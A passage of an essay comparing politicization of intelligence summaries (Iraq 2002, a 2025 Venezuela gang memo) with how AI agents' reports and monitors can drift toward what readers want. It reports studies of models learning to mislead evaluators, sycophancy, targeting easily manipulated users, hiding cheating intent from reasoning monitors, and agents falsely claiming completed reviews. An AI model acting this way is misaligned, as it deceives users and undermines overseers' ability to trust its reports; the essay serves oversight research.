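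Alarmist summaries can cause a reviewer to miss about as many real problems as summaries that understate them. The reviewer will discover a false alarm on opening the transcript, but has time to open only some transcripts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain a real problem, and that a summariser gives alarming titles to all 10 and to a tenth of the harmless runs. A reviewer who has time to open 50 of those 109 runs, chosen at random, will find between four and five of the real problems on average. If the summariser instead raised no false alarms but made half of the real problems sound routine, the reviewer would find the other five.

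## Summaries shaped by what the reader wants

The intelligence officer in charge of the Iraq White Paper attributed its extra certainty to style. Critics suspect that the agencies were giving the White House what it wanted. The text looks the same either way, so deciding between these explanations requires finding out how people came to write it.

### How a reader's wishes reach the writer

In an essay for the think tank FPRI, the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes indirect politicization from the direct form, which is open bullying. Writing for Lawfare, an analyst recalls a general in Baghdad in March 2005 who sat down at the analyst's laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. The general was due to speak to the president within the hour, and the analyst printed the new version.

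Indirect politicization works through signals about which conclusions officials hope for and what happens to people who do or don't supply them. Rovner (2017), in *Intelligence, Politicization, and the Russia Probe*, also describes "manipulation by appointment", in which a leader puts a reliable friend in charge of an agency and then doesn't need to pressure anyone. He expects politicization mainly when the political stakes are high and leaders have already taken a public position that the intelligence doesn't support.

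Some analysts work out for themselves what will be welcome. Rovner has no separate name for this, but he quotes Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, as saying that if officials ignore your work and keep asking about something else, you start to concentrate on that instead. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the CIA's own definition includes officers who skew their work, even unintentionally, to suit what they think policymakers prefer. This version is the most useful for AI oversight because it can happen even when the reader has done nothing wrong.

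Pressure is hard to distinguish from proper scrutiny. The commissioners told President Bush that the agencies do their best work when policymakers press them, "sometimes to the point of discomfort". Asking an analyst "what about this report?" once is good practice, but if a policymaker asks a fifth time with no new evidence, the analyst mostly learns which answer would make the questions stop.

Asking the same question repeatedly also makes a mistaken answer more likely. Suppose each reassessment has a 10% chance of mistakenly reaching the conclusion an official hopes for. If the official asks for five and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Real reassessments share analysts and evidence, so the true figure would be lower, but an official who keeps asking until the answer is welcome will still be misled in this way more often than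 one who asks only once.

The commissioners found that questions can also shape what officials read even when no one wants a particular answer. Senior officials who receive the President's Daily Brief often ask its briefers for more, and the agencies usually reply with further articles in the same format. One official's strong interest in a subject can therefore generate a series of articles. Other officials see the series but not the questions behind it, and may conclude that the subject has become more important.

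The same could easily happen with AI agents. If one reviewer asks for a closer look at agents that misuse passwords, the monitoring team will search harder, find more cases and write more reports. A manager who reads the weekly digest may then think misuse is increasing, when the team is only searching for it more. Stating how many runs the team searched and who asked for the search would prevent most of this confusion.

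### The dispute over Iraq

Two official inquiries looked for politicization in the Iraq assessments and reported none. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed more than 200 people and found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, or that Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA had that purpose or effect. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion, even using the CIA's broad definition of politicization.

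The committee's staff also sought out five people who might know of political influence, but none could point to a changed judgement on Iraq. One, a State Department analyst, had been under pressure over Cuba. He had edited an under secretary's speech about Cuban biological weapons, and by his account the under secretary berated him and later tried to have him taken off the subject. The analyst kept his job and continued to work on the subject.

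Another of the five, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said people generally understood which assessments civilian officials at the Pentagon would be receptive to. He could give no example of this affecting work on Iraq. But he had once told a Pentagon official that Israeli forces had "assassinated" terrorist leaders, and the official told him not to use the word. The analyst brought in articles from the Hebrew press that used the word, but he never used it again himself. It was a small change, but later readers of his briefings could not tell that he had dropped a word he had defended.

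Critics point to what the inquiries left out. The order that set up the WMD Commission did not authorise it to study how policymakers used intelligence. The Senate committee put off comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence until a second phase, published only in 2008, and the White House refused to let it see the President's Daily Briefs. These limits matter a good deal for judging whether officials misled the public, but less for judging whether analysts bent their judgements, because both inquiries asked the analysts about this directly.

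A stronger objection is that asking analysts is a poor way to detect politicization. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) cites Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, who was not surprised that the commission found none. Few analysts would admit that their own paper had been politicized, and in Pillar's experience successful politicization is nearly always subtle. Pillar also described a wish to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers unwelcome assessments, which Prados considers a form of self-censorship. Pillar's account is plausible, but it makes the charge of politicization hard to disprove, because an analyst's denial is then very weak evidence.

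There was certainly some pressure. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence who reviewed the CIA's work on Iraq, said senior officials had asked for the same papers again and again. When a journalist asked whether they did this until they got the answer they wanted, he replied, "There may have been some of that." But Kerr and his team also told the committee that nobody had changed a judgement as a result.

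The commission itself recorded behaviour that many people would call politicization. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre described managers who rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged judgements that didn't. An Energy Department analyst said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, two analysts who pressed for corrections had to leave the weapons centre. The commissioners attributed all this to bad management and a shared assumption that Saddam Hussein still had weapons. They noted that complaints about managers who made dissent difficult were slightly more common among CIA analysts as a whole (23% in a survey) than at the weapons centre (17%).

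So the two sides disagree more about what counts as politicization than about what happened. The inquiries found no case of an analyst changing a judgement to please an official. A broader definition would also include doubts that analysts never wrote down because they expected a bad reception. The inquiries found several signs of this but no way to measure its effect.

Prados supports the critics' case with a draft of the White Paper dated July 2002. Congress did not ask for the National Intelligence Estimate until September, so the draft predates the estimate it supposedly summarised. It had the same illustrations and many of the same arguments as the final version. Prados found that the later changes all added or sharpened charges against Iraq, and that they closely followed comments from a Pentagon policy office.

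The Senate committee had already reported in 2004 that work on the paper began in May 2002, after a White House meeting, and that an analyst had finished an early draft by 22 May. Both stories can be true because, by the committee's account, the main text came first and officials later took the Key Judgments from the estimate and put them at the front. The paper was therefore only partly a summary. It began as a case that the White House had asked for and later gained the authority of a formal estimate.

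The match with the Pentagon's comments is more troubling, but Prados inferred the connection from timing and content. Someone at the CIA may have accepted the comments because they were well founded or because of who sent them, and the documents don't show which.

If pressure alone explained the errors, as the simplest version of the critics' theory holds, the agencies should have done worst on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, where officials pushed hardest. In August 2002, Pentagon staff attended a meeting with analysts, objected to their draft and pressed a report that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The analysts made some changes but kept their main judgement that the evidence didn't show the relationship the Pentagon saw. On weapons, the CIA's head of analysis recalled less repeated questioning from officials, yet the agencies were badly wrong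 in the direction the White House favoured.

The difference may be that most analysts already believed in the weapons. An official's enthusiasm probably does the most damage when the writer already agrees, because then neither has a reason to check. Rovner puts more weight on pressure. He notes that the estimate raised the upper limit for Iraq's chemical stockpile from 100 tons to 500 without new information, using the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) is more cautious and holds that the shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, which still seems about right.

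### The Tren de Aragua memo

There is better evidence of what one official wanted in a 2025 dispute over the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, because he put it in emails. *Venezuela* (2025), by the National Intelligence Council, the senior officers who write the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, describes the gang as a loose network of local cells in at least seven South American and Caribbean countries.

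CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* pieces together the timeline from press reports. In late January 2025 the White House asked for an assessment of the gang. The council delivered it a month later, judging that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. On 15 March President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. The law is for use against countries at war with the United States or invading it. The New York Times then reported that the intelligence contradicted the legal argument.

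On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment. Kent argued that sending gang members to the United States was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government wasn't specifically giving them orders. On 3 April he wrote that the assessment needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

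The council finished the new version on 7 April. According to Just Security, this version softened the language but kept the original judgement. The FBI partly dissented. Its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate and used them to destabilise other countries, while most other agencies thought the evidence for this wasn't credible.

CSIS offers an innocent explanation for Kent's request. Policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a question, and new interviews with detained migrants may have come in since February. The final memo fits this explanation somewhat poorly, because the FBI's dissent in it cites reporting as of February 2024, more than a year earlier. The email of 3 April fits even less well, because it gives a political reason for the rewriting. Gabbard's office called the Times's account of the emails "false and fabricated", and Gabbard described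 the original leak as a politicization of intelligence.

After the memo became public in May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that her office said they had opposed Trump but gave no examples. Whatever the reason, other analysts saw two people with more than 25 years' experience each lose their posts soon after standing by an unwelcome judgement. The dismissals could influence later assessments more than any edit to this one.

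The wider conflict has continued. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that in June 2026 a new acting director removed roughly 50 career and political staff from the intelligence director's office within days. Myre (2026) reports in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that critics say the president is dismantling much of what the agencies built after the September 11 attacks. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and he now faces criminal charges in New York, so more evidence about his government's dealings with the gang may emerge. That evidence could show whether the council was right, but not why Kent wanted the memo changed.

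### Models trained on approval

Training can give a language model habits much like those of an analyst who has learned what readers like, even though the model has no career to protect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then adjust the first model so that the second model scores its answers higher. This improves the model when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but when they can't, it also rewards answers that merely look good.

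Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the model more convincing to people, but no better at the tasks. People accepted its wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

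Nobody had asked for a misleading model, so this case closely resembles an analyst who anticipates what the reader wants. But the model was a small one from 2023 and the judges were short of time, so the result shows that the effect can occur, not how large it is in current models.

Later work found the same tendency in deployed products, where it is usually called sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI released the update.

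Users' ratings can't be relied on to correct summaries that tell readers what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in its experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

A model may also learn to treat some readers differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. If feedback from real reviewers had a similar effect, a careful auditor could get honest reports from an agent that misleads its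 more trusting users.

A simple inequality shows when approval training favours a false report. Suppose an agent has finished only part of a job. If it admits this, its user approves with probability *a*. If it claims to have finished, the user discovers the truth with probability *q* and disapproves, and otherwise approves with probability *b*. The false claim earns more approval whenever

(1 − q)b > a, or equivalently q < 1 − a/b

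In a made-up example, users approve of 60% of an agent's admissions that it didn't finish a task, 95% of the false claims of success they miss, and none of the ones they catch. The agent then gets more approval by lying unless users catch at least 37% of its false claims. Overseers who can't catch that many can approve of honest admissions more often. If they approved of 90%, catching just over 5% of false claims would be enough. This suggests that how people react to an honest admission matters as much as their skill at spotting lies.

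Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025) trained a model with penalties for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

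The experiment tested reasoning text, not summaries. But an agent's final report is at least as exposed to this problem, because people read and rate it more often than any other part of the agent's output.

### Who the consumers are in AI oversight

At least three kinds of reader have an interest in what an AI-written summary contains. The user wants the task done, the developer wants to release the model, and the reviewer wants fewer alerts. Each can influence the AI that writes the summary, but the evidence for these influences varies widely.

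| Reader | How the reader could influence the summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Rates answers, and developers train models on the ratings | Good for ordinary answers, indirect for agents' self-reports |
| Developer | Penalises a model in training for what it discloses | One experiment on written reasoning, none yet on summaries |
| Developer | Chooses the summariser and its instructions, and reruns it after a bad result | Conjecture |
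| Reviewer | Dismisses alerts, and engineers then adjust the monitor to raise fewer like them | Reviewers have dismissed correct alerts, but the effect on a monitor is conjecture |

Smyth and colleagues found false claims of a full review in agents' self-reports. One would expect such claims from agents trained on approval, but the experiment didn't compare training methods, so the claims may have had another cause, such as an agent losing track of which files it had read.

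A summariser that reads other agents' transcripts should be more independent, because it is further from the user and its own work isn't at stake. But it has usually had the same general training, so it may have the same tendency to give reassuring answers, and its instructions often make clear who will read the summary.

A developer could influence the summary through reasonable decisions alone. Suppose a summariser misses a serious incident in one run out of ten. A team that sees an alarming report before a release may suspect a false alarm, adjust the instructions and run the summariser again. If the team is willing to rerun it up to four times and stops at the first clean report, it has the same 41% chance of getting a wrong answer as the official who asks for five papers. A team that got a clean report the first time would probably not rerun anything. Keeping every version of the report,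 including the rejected ones, would at least let someone else see what happened.

The reviewer's influence is the easiest to overlook because it can make a monitor's statistics improve. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real problems. A tired reviewer confirms 40 of these and dismisses the other ten, all of one unfamiliar kind, along with the 950 false alarms. Engineers then retrain the monitor on the reviewer's decisions. It now raises only 340 alerts, which include the 40 confirmed problems but none of the ten dismissed ones. The monitor has stopped reporting a fifth of the real problems, but by the reviewer's labels it still catches everything, and the share of alerts that the reviewer would confirm has risen from 4% to 12%.

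Part of this has happened. As an earlier section described, Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments. It is unknown whether any monitor learned to withhold flags as a result.

The people who investigated the Iraq estimate could not rerun 2002 with a president who had no opinion about Iraq, but a developer can give a summariser the same transcript many times and change only what it learns about the reader. One version of the instructions might mention that a release is planned for Friday, and another that the reader is an outside auditor. If the first version consistently produces milder reports, the reader's wishes are affecting the text. This comparison would not detect a preference for good news that training has built into the model, because that preference would soften both sets of reports equally. To detect it, the developer would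 need to give the summariser transcripts with known problems and count how many it reports.

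## How people read summaries, and what happens when they read the raw record instead

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq was about 90 pages long, almost twice the average. Its Key Judgments had fewer caveats than the text they summarized. The commissioners who investigated the estimate thought its length had misled readers by discouraging them from going beyond the Key Judgments and by suggesting that a great deal of evidence supported those judgments. Readers may therefore have trusted the Key Judgments more because of the longer text they hadn't read.

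### What senators read before the vote

The Senate voted to authorise war in the early hours of 11 October 2002, ten days after the agencies issued the estimate. *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, a June 2007 survey by The Hill, found 22 senators who said they had read the whole estimate before voting. The offices of another 38 said the senator had not read it or could not recall doing so, and 36 declined to comment or did not reply.

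The true number of readers is probably lower than 22. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org cites a 2004 Washington Post report. Congressional aides who guarded the copies told the Post that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. Jackson suspects that some senators exaggerated in 2007, when not having read the estimate had become embarrassing. The Senate Intelligence Committee says no record of the readers exists. By either count, most senators voted without reading the full estimate.

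Many had relied on briefings instead. John Kerry told The Hill that he read only the summary because he "got it from them straight", meaning from senior administration officials. Those officials were asking for authority to go to war, so their briefings were not an independent check on the summary.

It is less clear whether more reading would have changed the vote. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, found the full text "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war. Pat Roberts, who sat on the same committee, also read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Senators who chose to read 90 pages may also have been more sceptical to begin with. Jackson doubts that wider reading would have made much difference, because even the State Department's dissenting analysts saw signs of a limited nuclear effort.

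The full estimate was itself a summary of raw reporting. Even a senator who read every page would not have learned how much of it depended on Curveball.

### How people check a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft of how people check an AI agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and edits files. Its display lists the agent's actions, summarises each group of them, keeps screenshots and ends with a written answer. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

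In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Excluding runs that broke down or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 tuna recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The log entry was the agent's description of what it had done, and the evidence was in the browser, which the participant could also see. A detailed log is therefore not always a raw record, since parts of it may be the agent's claims.

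In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Others saw a problem and let it pass. One said that the agent wasn't using the official website, then added, "I'm just gonna trust it." A better display might help people notice errors, but it won't do much for those who already notice them and carry on.

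The second study tried three shorter displays of finished work:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, joined by arrows
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, plus the assumptions the agent had made

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
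|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers come from small counts (9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements), and each display had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier.

In their explanations, people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan much better than the misreading. But people also struggled when they couldn't see the process. Those using the specification complained of lost context and went back to the full display eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation.

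### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the agent's full list of steps. A tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking the mark opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

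The results are given as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that measures as unlike as seconds and confidence ratings can go on one scale:

g = J × (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The 41-second difference is about 0.67 of the 62-second standard deviation. J reduces this to 0.65, written as −0.65 because the time fell. Across all answers, right and wrong, the gain in speed was smaller, at −0.29.

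Accuracy rose only slightly with the new display, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers.

People also became more confident in their mistakes. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one (g = 0.85). With the old display, they were much less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones (5.0). With the new display, they were almost equally confident about both (4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones). Losing that difference would be serious for an organisation that asks reviewers to seek a second opinion when they feel unsure.

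The ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. The clear layout made the agent's claim look as if someone had checked it.

With so few participants, all these effects are uncertain. The confidence result is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which is almost no effect to a very large one. The interval for time spent on caught errors (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could improve accuracy or reduce it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday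 life.

The agents in these studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer agents should make fewer such errors, but they won't necessarily be easier to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

### What biologists found by looking behind the result

Passi and Singh based their report for the research institute Data & Society on fieldwork in a computational biology lab. The lab was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

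In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average the speed of each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so they would have passed any check of the output. When the team reviewed how the agent had reached them, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and nothing in the output would have shown why.

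Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked this by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds and relies on the data instead of the agent's account of it.

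The plot does not reveal every error. The laboratory uses the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, so a person needs to know about this particular mistake to look for it.

These are a few cases from one laboratory, with no count of how often such errors occur, but they show the kind of knowledge a reviewer needs. The biologists recognised the one-fly shortcut because they knew how the analysis should go, and someone without that knowledge could have read the whole transcript without noticing anything odd.

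Passi and Singh advise developers to aim for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency by showing the few signs that would let a particular user recognise a failure in time to act. An expert doing high-stakes work probably needs the detailed record, while a novice may need alerts and simplified summaries. This advice is realistic about people's time, but the Microsoft results are a reason for caution with novices, who are the least able to tell when a simplified summary is wrong and may trust it more because it is easy to read.

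### AI reviewers that reject more

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers were less easily persuaded than people by a detailed account of an agent's work. Five models reviewed 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as low prices and good service. The recommendation either met them all or broke one. The reviewing model also saw excerpts from customer reviews, always including the one that exposed any error.

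The researchers then varied the assistant's account of how it reached its choice. Some recommendations came with no account and some with a four-step summary. In others, the assistant gave a longer account and claimed to have checked every requirement. In the most elaborate version, it also claimed to have gone back and confirmed one particular requirement, which in the faulty cases was the one its recommendation failed to meet.

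In 4,551 judgements, the models almost never missed an error, whatever the account said. But they rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. When the review excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed accounts.

Chen and colleagues separate two things that a single accuracy score mixes together. Let H be the share of faulty recommendations that a model rejects, F the share of good ones that it rejects, and z a function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then:

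d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The quantity d′ measures how well the model tells good work from bad, and c measures how much evidence of a fault it requires before it rejects the work. A lower c means that it rejects more readily. Between no account and the most detailed one, d′ rose only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the models became readier to reject work without becoming much better at telling good from bad.

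Part of this suspicion arose because the excerpts were unlabelled. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt was about. Labelling the excerpts eliminated that reason and greatly reduced wrongful rejections. Even then, wrongful rejections rose with the length of the account in three of the five models, but barely changed in the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The worst affected was a Qwen model, which rejected 96% of good recommendations when it had unlabelled excerpts and the most detailed account. Its confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected an answer as when it rightly accepted one, so it was as poor a guide to accuracy as the confidence of people using Microsoft's new display.

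For 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, the unlabelled results imply that people given no account would miss 7 errors and wrongly reject 195 sound recommendations, while people given a detailed account would miss no errors and wrongly reject 300. The detailed account is worth having only if a missed error does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be the case when an agent is dangerous, but dangerous agents are also rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the same rates would mean about 208 extra false alarms in return for a small chance of catching one more bad run.

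AI reviewers may still be swayed by a persuasive write-up. Chen and colleagues always gave the model the decisive evidence, whereas the reviewers in Ryan Greenblatt's projects had to find the evidence themselves and sometimes believed that a cheating agent had succeeded. A model given a short list of evidence may challenge a long account claim by claim, while a model with a large project to search may rely on the account instead of searching. Nobody has yet tested both situations with the same models, or compared people and models on the same tasks.

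### The Pentagon staff who went back to the raw reports

The obvious remedy for misleading summaries is to read the raw record. Some officials wanted to read the raw Tonkin intercepts in 1964, and a small group at the Pentagon read raw intelligence before the Iraq war.

In July 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told three staff members to critically review the intelligence agencies' reporting on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Two of them were on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to the Pentagon's policy office under Douglas Feith. One of the two, an intelligence officer with 25 years' experience, wrote a memo called "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case". A senior DIA analyst went through its 26 points, and the agency disagreed with more than half of them.

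The group gave versions of a briefing on its work to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the Director of Central Intelligence and, in September, the White House. The briefing described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. One slide listed the alleged Prague meeting between a September 11 hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a "known contact", although the agencies had been unable to verify it.

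The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008) records the February 2007 hearing at which Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, presented his findings. He found the work lawful and authorised but "inappropriate". He also found that the intelligence only partly supported it, and that the staff had not always made clear where they disagreed with the agencies' consensus. Gimble's full report, quoted by Senator Carl Levin's office in *News from Senator Carl Levin of Michigan* (2007), added that the CIA and DIA both "disavowed" the idea of a mature, symbiotic relationship.

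Later evidence supported the agencies. In These Times' *Declassified DoD Report Confirms No Iraq-al Qaeda Link Before War* quotes a Washington Post article on the full report, according to which captured documents and interrogations of Saddam Hussein and two former aides "all confirmed" that his government had not cooperated directly with al-Qaeda. On this question, the people who went back to the raw reports were further from the truth than those who relied on the agencies' summaries.

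The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy rejected the criticism in its *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). It argued that the staff had marked every version of the briefing as a draft and that the officials they briefed knew it differed from the agencies' view. This is fairly convincing, since one slide in the White House version alleged "fundamental problems" with how the agencies assessed the evidence. Gimble's narrower complaint was that anyone presenting unvetted information has a duty to present both sides.

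The office's better argument is that reading the raw reports exposed a real omission. In early 2002 the memo's author found a 1998 CIA report saying that Osama bin Laden had requested and received training from an Iraqi service. She obtained the two reports behind it, found that other publications had left the information out, and asked DIA to circulate it. By her account, a senior military intelligence analyst objected that this would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". He also said the information was old and asked how she knew it was true. Those are fair concerns about a source, but the remark about Wolfowitz suggests that he was also thinking about who might use the information. If so, this was politicization against the policymakers' wishes, and someone who read only the finished reports could not have discovered it.

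At the hearing, Senator James Inhofe pointed out that policymakers' questions had also led some analysts to recheck the files and find overlooked reporting. Gimble agreed that they had made adjustments, but he understood these to be minor.

So the policy staff's mistake was in how they selected from the raw intelligence, not in reading it. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 reports on two groups that do not cooperate, and 3% of the reports wrongly suggest that they do. Someone told to look for cooperation will find about 30 such reports, enough to fill a 26-point memo. Every item may be an accurate quotation from a genuine report. The official who reads the memo has no way of knowing about the other 970, and so depends just as much on someone else's selection as before.

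Raw reports also take skill to judge. The Prague report came from the Czech intelligence service, which trusted its source and, according to the hearing, did not change its mind until 2006. An official who sees only that a friendly service believes its informant will naturally give the report some weight. Analysts are supposed to ask how the informant could have known. But skill was not enough here, since the memo's author was an experienced analyst.

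The same could happen with agent transcripts. In a run with 554 tool calls, a reviewer who suspects sabotage will probably find a dozen commands that look strange out of context, and one who hopes to release the model will find a dozen that look responsible. Reviewers are somewhat protected against this if they read the transcript to answer a question set in advance and record the evidence against their conclusion as well as for it.

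### What each form of access is good for

| What the reader gets | Good for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary | Keeping track of many runs and choosing which to open | Concluding that a particular run was clean |
| A checklist of requirements and assumptions, linked to the transcript | A user who knows what the task required and needs to find the agent's unstated choices | Readers who will take the ticks on trust, if the ticks come from the agent's own account |
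| A few pieces of direct evidence, such as a plot, a test result or the contents of a shopping cart | An expert who knows what a correct result looks like | Faults that leave that evidence looking normal |
| The full transcript | Finding out how a particular result or incident came about | Routine review of long runs, or estimating how common a problem is from transcripts picked because they looked suspicious (random samples, covered in a later section, are better for this) |

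The participant had a log, a written summary, a set of screenshots and a live view of the browser, but could have checked the pizza order just by counting the items in the cart.

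## Writing standards that AI summaries could borrow from intelligence analysis

Overseers can check a summary quickly if it cites the evidence and keeps it separate from the writer's conclusions. American intelligence analysts have had written rules about both since 2007, and several of them would work well for summaries of agents' work.

### What ICD 203 requires

The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, first issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007, under the law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the director's office and contains nine analytic tradecraft standards. Analysts should:

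1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments
3. distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. be relevant to the consumer and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how their judgments have changed or stayed the same
8. make accurate judgments
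9. use visual information where it helps

ODNI's companion directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, explains how to meet the first standard. Under it, analysts add a numbered citation wherever a judgment depends on a source, and cite the most original usable source. They also describe each source, including its access to the information, its possible motives and whether someone may be using it to deceive. The directive strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, covering the most important ones and any that corroborate or contradict each other. An honest statement of this kind in the 2002 estimate would have shown how much of the case for the mobile plants rested on Curveball.

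When an analyst relies on a source that may disappear, such as a phone call or a changeable web page, ICD 206 also requires the agency to keep a record of it for at least a year. AI agents often rely on such material, and a website or database may look quite different by the time someone reviews the run. One weakness in the directive is that agencies remove the sourcing from any version they publish, so the public can't see when the evidence is thin.

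For uncertainty, ICD 203 has a scale with two sets of terms, and analysts should keep to one set:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
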